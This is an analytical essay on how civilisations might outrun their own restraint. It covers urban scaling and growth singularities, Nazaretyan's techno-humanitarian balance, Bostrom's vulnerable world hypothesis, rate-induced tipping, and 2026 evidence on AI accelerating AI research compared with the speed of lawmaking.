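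In this model, the main danger is instability. If a household's wealth rises by 60 per cent one year and falls by 50 per cent the next, its average growth rate is 5 per cent a year, but it ends up 20 per cent poorer. Growth lasts only if people keep such swings small, for example by saving in good years. American cities have been well within the safe range.

The exponents are also a problem. Bettencourt and colleagues measured them by comparing different cities at one date, but the growth equation requires exponents for a single city as it grows. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, show that the two kinds of exponent can be very different. Across 363 American metropolitan areas in 2006, total wages had an exponent of 1.13. When they followed each area from year to year between 1969 and 2015, the average exponent was between 4 and 5.

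An exponent of 4 or 5 mostly reflects growth that has little to do with city size, though taken literally it would make the singularity far more threatening. For example, if a city's population rises by 10 per cent while its total wages rise by 50 per cent, the exponent is 4.3, even if wages rose just as much everywhere else. Inflation may add to the effect, as it does in Bettencourt's similar data.

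The two kinds of exponent can fall on opposite sides of 1. According to *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019), larger Chinese cities use less built-up land per person than smaller ones (an exponent of 0.91), but Chengdu used more land per person as it grew between 2000 and 2016 (1.15).

Bettencourt argues that researchers can translate between the two, and *'Rosetta stone' for urban scaling makes sense of how cities change* (2020) describes his method. In *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* (2020), Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues tested a similar approach on more than 5,500 Brazilian cities. After they subtracted the growth common to the whole country, the exponents for economic output clustered around the value from comparing cities, but those for the length of water pipes did not. The raw exponents also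 came close to that value among the fastest-growing cities, but only 13 cities had more than quadrupled in population.

Marquis and Barthelemy object that the agreement appears only after this subtraction, and so does not describe what any city went through. Removing the national trend seems reasonable in a study of city size, but it does not help with the world as a whole, because there is no larger economy whose growth could be subtracted and no second world for comparison. Nobody has measured β for a global city, and it is hard to see how anyone could separate the effect of its size from that of its technology.

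Even a connected world might not scale like a city. *How the geometry of cities determines urban scaling laws* attributes the scaling exponents to the physical layout of cities. One of the researchers, quoted by the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, says people build cities so that "infrastructure and people meet". If this layout produces the exponents, connecting people online might not reproduce them.

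### The objections of 2024

Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that they have no evidence yet for their hypothesis, and list the assumptions it needs, including the growth equation and the step from cities to the world. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) focus on that step in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, arguing that a pattern at one level need not hold at another. For example, comparisons between countries suggested that eating fat causes breast cancer, but studies of individuals found no such link.

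Wong and Bartlett mention Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá as great cities that people abandoned. Jackson and Criado-Perez also reject these examples, arguing that neighbours and successors took over much of what the cities had built and learned, so civilisation as a whole reorganised. This is a good answer to the claim that such cases show how a civilisation ends, but it is less reassuring for a fully connected world, which would have no neighbours to take over. It also leaves out the people who lived through the local collapses.

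Jackson and Criado-Perez think that several things could keep a civilisation's growth under control. Societies differ, so some reach a problem early and others can learn from their mistakes, as engineers elsewhere did after the Chernobyl accident. The scaling exponents also differ. For crime in India, β is 0.87, so larger Indian cities have less crime per person. Researchers can warn governments in advance, as Wong and Bartlett do in their article. Governments may also get better at regulating growth, partly with the help of AI, and this ability may itself grow superlinearly.

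They concede that superlinear scaling has continued even though city governments also learn from one another. They add that governments often ignore research, notably on climate change. Their case is weakest on speed, because burnout is a claim about speed and their examples of successful learning don't show that it gets faster. Research on messenger RNA vaccines, one of their examples, took decades before the vaccines were ready for use in the COVID-19 pandemic. But the research was available when people needed it, which suggests that a society can build up knowledge before it knows which crisis will require it.

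### What choosing stability would require

Wong and Bartlett leave open most of the practical questions about homeostatic awakening. They ask what a society should aim for in place of growth, whether new ideas depend on growth, and whether people could agree to the change.

In their equation, when β is above 1, resources exactly cover maintenance at only one population size, and this balance is unstable. The city grows if its population is slightly above that size and shrinks if it is slightly below. At β = 1.2, a 10 per cent fall in population lowers maintenance needs by 10 per cent but resources by 12 per cent. A society that wanted to stay the same size would therefore have to keep correcting any growth or decline, or spend its surplus on something that does not lead to further growth, such as shorter working hours or care for the old.

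Wong and Bartlett give Bhutan as an example of a country that has chosen another aim. Its government tries to maximise "Gross National Happiness" instead of economic output, and gives weight to conservation, culture and good government. They admit that Bhutan may be a special case, since it was never close to burnout. Many young Bhutanese have also moved to Australia for better-paid work, so a country that puts less weight on income may lose people to countries that prioritise it.

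They also describe three "mini-awakenings": the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the cut in nuclear weapons from more than 70,000 warheads to fewer than 14,000, and the moratorium on commercial whaling. These are real achievements, though whaling was already declining for other reasons. In each case governments restricted one dangerous thing that inspectors could count or measure. None of them had to give up economic growth. Manufacturers, for example, kept selling refrigerators with different coolants. The examples are better evidence that societies can stop particular kinds of damage than that they can abandon growth.

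Stopping particular kinds of damage may be enough. If the danger lies in energy use, emissions or weapons, governments can limit those directly and let knowledge and medicine keep advancing. In Wong and Bartlett's model, this would not be enough, because any growth with β above 1 leads back to a singularity. But the evidence for the model is too weak to justify giving up all growth.

A society may also stop growing without deciding to, and Wong and Bartlett allow for this. Japan's population has fallen by several million since its peak around 2010, because people had fewer children. Trains, hospitals and elections still work, although villages are emptying and fewer workers support more pensioners. So a modern society can stop growing without the runaway decline that the equation implies. But its pensions and public debts are harder to manage, because earlier governments expected growth when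 they set them up.

For the whole world to choose stability, rival states would have to trust one another to keep to the same limits, since a country that kept growing could gain a military or commercial advantage. A world authority could enforce the limits, but it would remove the variety that Jackson and Criado-Perez rely on. If its policy were wrong, there would be no society with a different policy to learn from.

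## When destructive power outgrows restraint

In the model of growing cities, a crisis comes when the next invention arrives too late, but Akop Nazaretyan, a political psychologist at the Institute of Oriental Studies in Moscow, worried about inventions that arrive before people have learned not to ruin themselves with them. Nazaretyan (2009) argued in *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes* that the more powerful a society's weapons and means of production become, the more restraint its members need for it to survive. He called this the law of techno-humanitarian balance but acknowledged that its universality was still a hypothesis.

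Nazaretyan started from the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's view that animals with dangerous natural weapons, such as lions, also have strong instincts against killing their own kind. The ancestors of humans had weak teeth and claws, and presumably only weak instincts against killing one another. Once they had stone tools, they could do so easily. Nazaretyan thought that many groups of early toolmakers may have destroyed themselves this way, and that the survivors developed the first cultural restraint, a fear that the dead would take revenge. This is speculation, because skeletons can provide evidence of violent deaths but not of what the killers feared.

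### Safer from nature and less safe from itself

Nazaretyan distinguished two kinds of stability:

Si = f₁(R)/f₂(T)

Se = g(T)

Internal stability, Si, is a society's ability to avoid disasters of its own making. It rises with the quality of cultural regulation, R, the values and norms that restrain people, and falls as technological power, T, increases. External stability, Se, is the ability to withstand outside shocks such as droughts, earthquakes and invasions, and it rises with T. Nazaretyan did not specify the functions f₁, f₂ and g.

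In the simplest version, internal stability (Si) would equal restraint (R) divided by technological power (T). If restraint doubled while technology became ten times as powerful, internal stability would still fall to a fifth of its former level. External stability, however, would rise. Nazaretyan cites evidence that natural disasters kill fewer people in technologically advanced countries, although they do more economic damage there. But a country that can build satellites and flood defences can also build nuclear missiles, and then a false alarm or a reckless leader may do more harm than any flood. He therefore expected people to cause a growing share of crises over the course of history.

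Nazaretyan expected stability to turn into stagnation in societies where restraint far exceeds power, and gave Confucian China as an example.

He also thought that restraint tends to weaken just when people need more of it. A run of successes makes them feel all-powerful, so they expect resources to last for ever and look forward to "small victorious wars". He cited experiments in which emotional tension made people think in simpler terms, and argued that R then falls while T is rising. He illustrated this with photographs of happy crowds in European capitals in August 1914. But such photographs don't show the people who stayed at home, and in much of rural France the news of war caused dismay.

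### Seven crises and their solutions

Nazaretyan believed that most societies collapsed when their destructive power outgrew their restraint. He also believed that on at least seven occasions, which are his turning points, people in a large and varied region found a way to avoid collapse.

| Period | What had become dangerous | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5–1.2 million years ago | The first stone tools | Fear of the dead limited killing within groups |
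| 40,000–35,000 years ago | Unclear | Better tools, developed speech and cave painting |
| 10th–8th millennium BC | Overhunting with spears, traps and bows | Farming and herding; warriors took tribute from farmers instead of killing them |
| 5th–3rd millennium BC | Bronze tools, population growth and rivalry over land | Cities, irrigation, writing and law |
| Mid-first millennium BC | Cheap iron weapons | Universal ideas of good and evil |
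| 18th–19th century | Deforestation, crowded cities and bloodier wars | Industry, together with humanism and wider education |
| From the mid-20th century | Nuclear weapons and pollution | Arms and environmental agreements; outcome still open |

The fifth case illustrates the argument. Bronze weapons were expensive, so kings fought with small professional armies. Iron was cheap enough to arm all the men, and battles became so bloody that they threatened the most advanced states. Rulers boasted in stone inscriptions of how many enemies they had killed. Then, in the age of the Buddha, Confucius and the Hebrew prophets, success began to count for more than the number killed. When Cyrus of Persia captured Babylon in 539 BC, he announced that he had come to protect its people and their gods.

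But iron production had spread in the Middle East from the 12th and 11th centuries BC, more than five hundred years earlier. With a gap that long, almost any change in religion or politics could be mistaken for a response to iron. The new ideas also did not reliably restrain people. In 146 BC the Romans destroyed Carthage and sold the survivors into slavery. For the second case, Nazaretyan admits that the nature of the crisis is unclear, and he infers from the later breakthrough that there was one. Some of his figures are also far too high. He writes that the Thirty Years War killed 80 to 90 per cent of the adult men in Central Europe, whereas historians usually estimate that the German lands lost between 15 and 40 per cent of their population, much of it to disease.

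In his "redundant variety rule", Nazaretyan argued that a society's ability to change in a crisis depends largely on marginal groups that the majority had neglected or despised. Their habits seem useless in normal times but may suit the new conditions. The English Quakers fit this pattern. The law kept them out of the universities and public office, and in the 18th century they founded far more ironworks and banks than their numbers would suggest.

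The rule would be hard to use for prediction, because most marginal groups never solve a crisis and we remember the few that did. But it gives a practical reason for tolerance, because a government that wipes out unpopular ways of life cannot know which of them its successors will need.

### How to calculate the bloodshed ratio

If restraint has kept up with weapons, violence should not have become more common as weapons improved. To check this, Nazaretyan calculated a "bloodshed ratio" for each century:

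Bloodshed ratio = (W + Q + E)/(P₁ + P₂ + P₃)

W is the number of deaths in war, Q the number from political repression and E the number from everyday violence. He adds P₁, P₂ and P₃, the world's population at the beginning, middle and end of the century, to approximate the number of people who lived during that century.

For the 20th century the three populations add up to about 10.1 billion. Nazaretyan estimated that wars killed between 100 and 120 million people, including indirect victims, or about 1 per cent. For the 19th century he gave 35 million out of 3 billion, which is about the same. Adding repression and everyday violence raised the 20th-century total to as much as 4 or 5 per cent. (He also wrote that the three kinds of violence killed roughly equal numbers, which would give only about 3 per cent.)

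These figures depend heavily on which death estimates are used. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, cites Chinese historians who estimate that 60 to 100 million people died in the Opium Wars and the Taiping rebellion alone. Their estimate raises the 19th-century ratio for war from about 1 per cent to between 2 and 3 per cent, and turns a level trend into a steep fall.

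The denominator is also a problem, because about six tenths of the 10.1 billion are people alive in 2000, most of whom were born long after the world wars. The Second World War killed about 73 million of the 2.3 billion people then alive, or roughly 3 per cent in six years. Rapid population growth later in the century makes the century as a whole look safer than it was for people who lived through its worst years.

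For earlier periods, Nazaretyan relied on indirect evidence, such as anthropologists' reports that murder is a leading cause of death in tribal societies. The data for recent years are much better. Between 2000 and 2010, wars, repression and everyday violence killed about 500,000 people a year out of nearly 7 billion. A century at that rate, with a constant population, would have a bloodshed ratio of about 0.24 per cent. He thought this was the lowest level in history, but that the situation had worsened from 2011.

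### Why a long peace proves little

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, dispute that anyone can infer a decline in war from such data. They collected 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and found that the largest wars dominate the total. Among large conflicts, the chance that a war kills more than x people falls roughly as

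x^(−α), with α ≈ 0.67

A war ten times as deadly is therefore about a fifth as likely. Since it kills ten times as many people, each tenfold step in size adds about twice as much to the average death toll as the step before. The average would be infinite if the world's population did not limit it. Allowing for this limit, and scaling deaths to today's population, Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average for conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths is about 37 million, twice the average of the wars that have happened. The historical record understates the danger of war because the worst possible wars are too rare to be in it.

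A few peaceful decades are weak evidence that major wars have become less likely. Wars with more than 5 million deaths have come 93 years apart on average. If they happen at random at that rate, the chance of a sixty-year gap is e^(−60/93), or about 52 per cent. A gap would have to last almost 280 years before its probability fell below 5 per cent. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data don't establish whether the level of violence has changed.

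They also object to dividing deaths by population, as the bloodshed ratio does. Historians have put the deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in 8th-century China at 13 million, over 5 per cent of the world's population at the time and equivalent to about 390 million people in 2015. But the true figure may be only a tenth as high, because part of the evidence is a drop in the tax census, and the rebellion may have reduced the number of census-takers as well as taxpayers. Dividing by a small population magnifies the error. Dividing by population is still the right way to calculate how likely a person was to die violently, but it requires better data, which may not exist.

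This criticism weakens a claim of decline more than it weakens Nazaretyan's basic argument. He estimated that weapons had become about a million times as powerful in the century before the nuclear age. If the share of people killed in war has shown no clear trend since then, something, though not necessarily restraint, has kept people from using most of that power.

### Restraint without a measure

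Nazaretyan wrote that R has at least three parts: the complexity of a society's organisation, the amount of information in its culture, and the complexity of an average person's thinking. In 2009 he was still working out how to measure them, and he repeated the equation in 2017 without values for R or T. Until someone can measure R separately, the reasoning risks being circular, because a society's restraint is judged by whether it survived. To test the law, researchers would need to measure restraint before they knew the outcome. For example, they could score how well leaders take account of an opponent's position in their speeches, then see whether low scores predict wars.

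R may also combine things that work against each other. In *The Polyfurcation Century*, Nazaretyan (2018) writes that tribes, states and religions have traditionally limited violence among their own members by directing it at a common enemy. European armies lost about 106,000 soldiers in 19th-century colonial wars, while millions of people in the colonies died. Europe could therefore look restrained at home while being extremely violent elsewhere. The world as a whole has no outside enemy, so Nazaretyan hoped that a common cause, such as preventing nuclear war, could unite people instead. To encourage this, he proposed courses in cosmic and human history, a modest remedy for a danger he thought could end civilisation.

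The most dramatic example in the 2009 article is a tribe of mountain Khmer who obtained American carbines during the Vietnam War. They supposedly killed off the local animals and then shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains. Nazaretyan's only source is a Russian article from 1994, and he doesn't give the tribe's name, a date or any numbers. He calls it Palaeolithic, although the highland peoples of the region were farmers who used iron. The war around them could also have emptied a village without any failure of restraint.

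The Māori of New Zealand are a better-documented case. After tribes acquired muskets from European traders in the early 19th century, they fought wars that killed perhaps 20,000 people. The fighting died down in the 1830s. Christianity may have helped, which would support Nazaretyan. But by then most tribes had muskets and an attacker could no longer expect an easy victory, so fear of retaliation may have kept the peace without any improvement in morals.

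The same doubt applies to nuclear weapons. Nazaretyan saw the test bans and the avoidance of nuclear war as evidence that culture had adjusted to the bomb. Others credit deterrence or luck. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, while scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the danger had always been very low. If Kennedy was right, the world survived partly by chance, which the equation does not include.

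### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) gives luck a much larger role. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

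Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Scientists could not keep the method secret for long, and governments could not remove such common materials. People would eventually set off bombs in many cities, out of hatred, for extortion or out of curiosity. In reality a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but the physicists who first thought of a chain reaction did not know that a bomb would be this difficult to build.

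Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly all serious crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over ten years. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

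Bombs that are easy to make are only one way the world could be vulnerable. A new weapon could give a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first. Millions of people could each have a reason to do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as with a much worse form of global warming. Or an experiment could go wrong in a way nobody foresaw. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one of its ingredients.

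Bostrom writes that no civilisation seems to have been destroyed by its own inventions, while Nazaretyan thought that most civilisations that fell had destroyed the basis of their own existence. They differ partly over definitions, because Nazaretyan includes societies that cut down their forests or exhausted their soil, and Bostrom treats such cases as the loss of local populations.

They also disagree about how much better values would help. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the world has about 8,300 of them. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person or many thousands to cause devastation with a future weapon, so halving their number through education would probably not bring it below the number needed. Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nazaretyan's R describes a society as a whole, but when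 weapons are cheap enough, the outcome depends on its most destructive members. Better values would do more to prevent war between states, because only a few governments have to change. A weapon that rewarded striking first would be much less worrying if rival powers regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom concludes that only two changes would protect the world against most black balls. One is preventive policing good enough to stop practically anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. The other is global governance that can settle the most dangerous disputes between states and enforce bans on weapons.

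He illustrates the first with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI programs check the recordings as they come in, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He adds that a government could not build such a system in the hours or days after a dangerous discovery became public, so it might have to be ready beforehand, even if nobody switched it on.

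Bostrom acknowledges the risk of tyranny. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and if a harmful ideology took over a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system, but safeguards against permanent rule would have to restrain the people who controlled the cameras. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh this danger.

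Surveillance might also create more of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule drives some of its victims to want destruction. His main example is a scientist in a novel by Liu Cixin who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and whether surveillance would still reduce the danger depends on the size of the effect. If the police caught 99 out of 100 plotters, oppression would have to make plotters more than a hundred times as common to leave the world worse off. If they caught only half, doubling the number of plotters would cancel the benefit, and a new system would probably catch closer to half.

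Constant surveillance would have another drawback if Nazaretyan's redundant variety rule is right. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which sought biological and nuclear weapons and released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, was a marginal group, as the Quakers once were. A government that watched all such groups closely might stop the next Aum Shinrikyo, but Bostrom himself expects that people under constant surveillance would become more guarded and conventional. Fewer of them would try the unpopular ideas that a later crisis might require.

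Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that governments could steer research away from the dangerous ones. But a detailed map would be just as useful to someone looking for a weapon. Bostrom also proposes narrower measures that don't require watching everyone, such as background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, and leaving the manufacture of DNA to a few closely monitored companies instead of selling DNA-making machines to anyone. These measures would cover only some of the possible black balls, but they would restrict freedom only slightly, and they make sense even for someone who doubts that the urn contains a black ball.

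## When change moves faster than institutions can follow

Even a modest safeguard, such as background checks for laboratory staff, takes time to agree on and turn into law, and a dangerous invention may cause harm before then. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in a society's tools and the changes in laws and customs that the new tools require.

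One of William Ogburn's main examples of institutions lagging behind technology was industrial accidents. By about 1870 American factories and railways were injuring large numbers of workers, but the courts still applied rules from the age of the small workshop. An injured worker had to sue, and usually lost if he or a workmate had been careless. Most states introduced compensation without proof of fault only after 1910. New York passed such a law in 1910, but its highest court struck it down in 1911, and voters had to amend the state constitution in 1913 to allow a new one. Germany, which used much the same machines, had passed a compulsory accident insurance law in 1884, so the length of a lag depends on politics as well as on technology.

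A lag of this kind can last for decades without bringing a society down. American institutions kept working between 1870 and 1910, though people who lost limbs in factories bore the harm. A lag could become a system crisis only if there were a speed of change at which institutions stopped catching up at all.

### When a lag becomes a break

A system can break down because conditions change too fast, even if it would have survived the same change made slowly. *Tipping points in open systems* (2012), a paper about the climate by the mathematician Peter Ashwin and colleagues, describes this effect, known as rate-induced tipping. Banks can fail the same way. A bank makes loans that last for years with money its depositors can withdraw at any time, so it can repay everyone over ten years but not in a week. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and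 regulators closed the bank the next day.

The simplest equation with this behaviour is

dx/dt = (x + L)² − m

Here x is the condition of the system, L is an outside condition that keeps rising, and m is a fixed positive number. The left side, dx/dt, is the speed at which x changes. If we apply the equation loosely to a society, L would be the level of technology and x the state of the society's institutions.

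If L stands still, x settles at −L − √m and returns there after a small disturbance. A second, higher balance point lies at −L + √m, and if anything pushes x above it, x rises without limit. If L rises at a steady rate r, both balance points fall at that rate, and x has to follow them. But x cannot fall faster than m, because the square in the equation is never negative and so the right side is never less than −m.

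Writing y for x + L gives

dy/dt = y² − (m − r)

If r is below m, y settles at −√(m − r), and x keeps pace with L at a constant distance from its resting point, much like one of Ogburn's lags. If r is above m, the right side is always positive, so x cannot keep up and y reaches infinity in a finite time. The table shows what happens when m is 4 and x starts at its resting point.

| Speed of change r | Constant lag | Result |
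|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | Keeps up |
| 3 | 1.00 | Keeps up |
| 3.9 | 1.68 | Keeps up |
| 4.1 | None | Runs away after 9.4 units of time |
| 5 | None | Runs away after 2.7 |
| 8 | None | Runs away after 1.2 |

No level of L is dangerous in itself. At a speed of 3, L can rise forever and the system will follow. The system can also survive a short burst above the speed limit. At a speed of 5, x recovers if L stops rising within about 2.2 units of time, before x crosses the upper balance point.

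The equation is only an analogy for institutions. Nobody has measured m for a parliament, and a single number can't describe the state of a country's courts, schools and ministries. People can also see a change coming and prepare for it, whereas x reacts only to the present value of L. But the equation does show that institutions which have always caught up might still fail to do so when change is faster. It also suggests slowing the change or raising the speed limit as remedies.

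### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will bring a burst of this kind. Its first premise is that AI will substitute for human researchers. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the paper estimates that AI's potential contribution grows about 25-fold. This is because the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold a year, and the amount needed to run a model of a given ability falls to a tenth.

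With growth rates this different, AI would overtake human researchers very suddenly. Suppose AI does a twenty-fifth as much research as people do. A year later it does as much as they do, and total effort has roughly doubled. After another year it does 25 times as much as they do, and total effort has grown about 25-fold in two years. Many people might not have noticed anything unusual during the first year.

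From this, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century's worth of technological progress would probably fit into less than a decade. Their growth rates allow a rough check. If human research effort kept growing by 4 per cent a year, the next hundred years would contain about 1,250 times as much research as this year. AI effort that started equal to human effort and grew 25-fold a year would reach that total in about 2.6 years. Limits on electricity and chips will probably slow the growth, but even if AI effort grew only fivefold a year, it would reach the same total in less than five years.

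The calculation counts only the thinking involved in research. A drug trial also has to wait for patients to get better or worse, and a new particle accelerator takes years to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such fields would speed up less than mathematics or computer science. Much of the last century's progress also consisted of building things such as power grids and sewers, which takes physical work as well as ideas. "A century in a decade" is therefore plausible for some fields but doubtful for technology as a whole.

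The next premise is that decision-making would not speed up to match, because people would still need time to read, argue and sleep. If everything in history had happened ten times faster, including human thought, events would have followed the same course. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration without faster thought to living through the last century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

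They apply the same tenfold compression to the Cuban missile crisis, which would shrink from 13 days to about 31 hours. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October 1962. That day he and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing the missile sites, but on 22 October he announced a naval blockade instead. On the compressed timetable, they would have had about 14 hours to change their minds, rather than six days. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

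The last premise is that some decisions cannot wait for better AI advice, even if the systems that cause the acceleration could eventually help people handle it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some dangers will arrive before trustworthy superhuman advisers do, and that some solutions work only if people adopt them early. For example, rivals may accept an agreement to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but the winner has little reason to sign afterwards.

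All of this can happen if technology speeds up a great deal and institutions do not, even without a hostile machine or a wicked government. In 2026 there is evidence on both conditions.

### What AI has done to the speed of AI research

Between August and October 2026, staff from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

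The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score for Anthropic's models has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training is not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

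Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, which surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, so the public may see it late.

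Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that doubling the rate of progress requires ten times as much research labour. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each normally contributes half and computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it requires nine times as much labour. New methods also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to ten. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

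Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calls the figure very uncertain. She expects the acceleration to compound, since better AI would speed up researchers further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now forecast that AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Some of them wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of an intelligence explosion, and they calculate that the acceleration is five months ahead of that scenario.

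Yet by the same estimate, if researchers really are ten times faster, the laboratory as a whole is only twice as fast, because experiments still take time and computing power. The laboratory belongs to a company that develops the technology, employs experts in it and has strong reasons to use it, so a ministry or hospital would probably gain less.

OpenAI's data also show that AI agents do better at some research tasks than others. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. But Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

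Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data undermine forecasts of an explosion. Extrapolation from benchmarks suggests that the best models in September should have succeeded four times out of five at tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. The corresponding figure is about 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal data, a 133-fold difference, and about 9 minutes in Google's. Part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks. Researchers probably give an agent harder work as it improves, which holds down its success rate, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. Naam also lacked comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. But a gap of more than a hundredfold is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of how well models do ordinary work.

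AI is weakest at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing new tests for AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study next requires the same kind of judgment, so this weakness could limit the feedback loop, but it could also disappear quickly, as earlier weaknesses have.

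### How long institutions take

The table gives the time from a first formal proposal to a rule in force.

| Measure | Proposal | In force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland, October 1958 | March 1970 | 11 years, 5 months |
| EU data protection regulation | January 2012 | May 2016 | 4 years, 4 months |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years, 3 months |
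| US bank rescue | 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 13 days |
| UK Coronavirus Act | 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 6 days |

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, do not yet belong in the table. Governments discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva for 13 years before agreeing, on 21 November 2026, to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts now have two years to draft a text and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

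A rule in force may still have little effect at first. Companies had two more years to comply with the data protection regulation, and the first bans in the AI Act applied only from February 2025. Technology can also change while a law is being drafted. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as hiring or policing. ChatGPT, which has no single use, appeared in November 2022, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through. At twice the earlier pace, AI makes six and a half years' worth of progress during a 39-month legislative process.

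Legislatures move fastest when an emergency is already visible and the remedy is to spend money or extend powers the government already has. The US Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue in 13 days, even though the House of Representatives voted it down once. Regulators can also act quickly when they already have the powers they need. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT four months after its release, under a law the European Union had adopted years earlier for other reasons. Responses have been slow when states first had to agree on a new rule, which most proposals for governing advanced AI would require.

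Noticing a change also takes time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, based on what it expected from future models. If METR is right about July, a company can be late in applying its own rule to its own data, and a government, which sees less of that data, would usually be even later.

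### Adoption as the brake

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that invention sets the pace of change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without escaping their control. By "normal" they mean that AI will affect the world as other powerful technologies have, through a long series of human decisions about where and how to use it.

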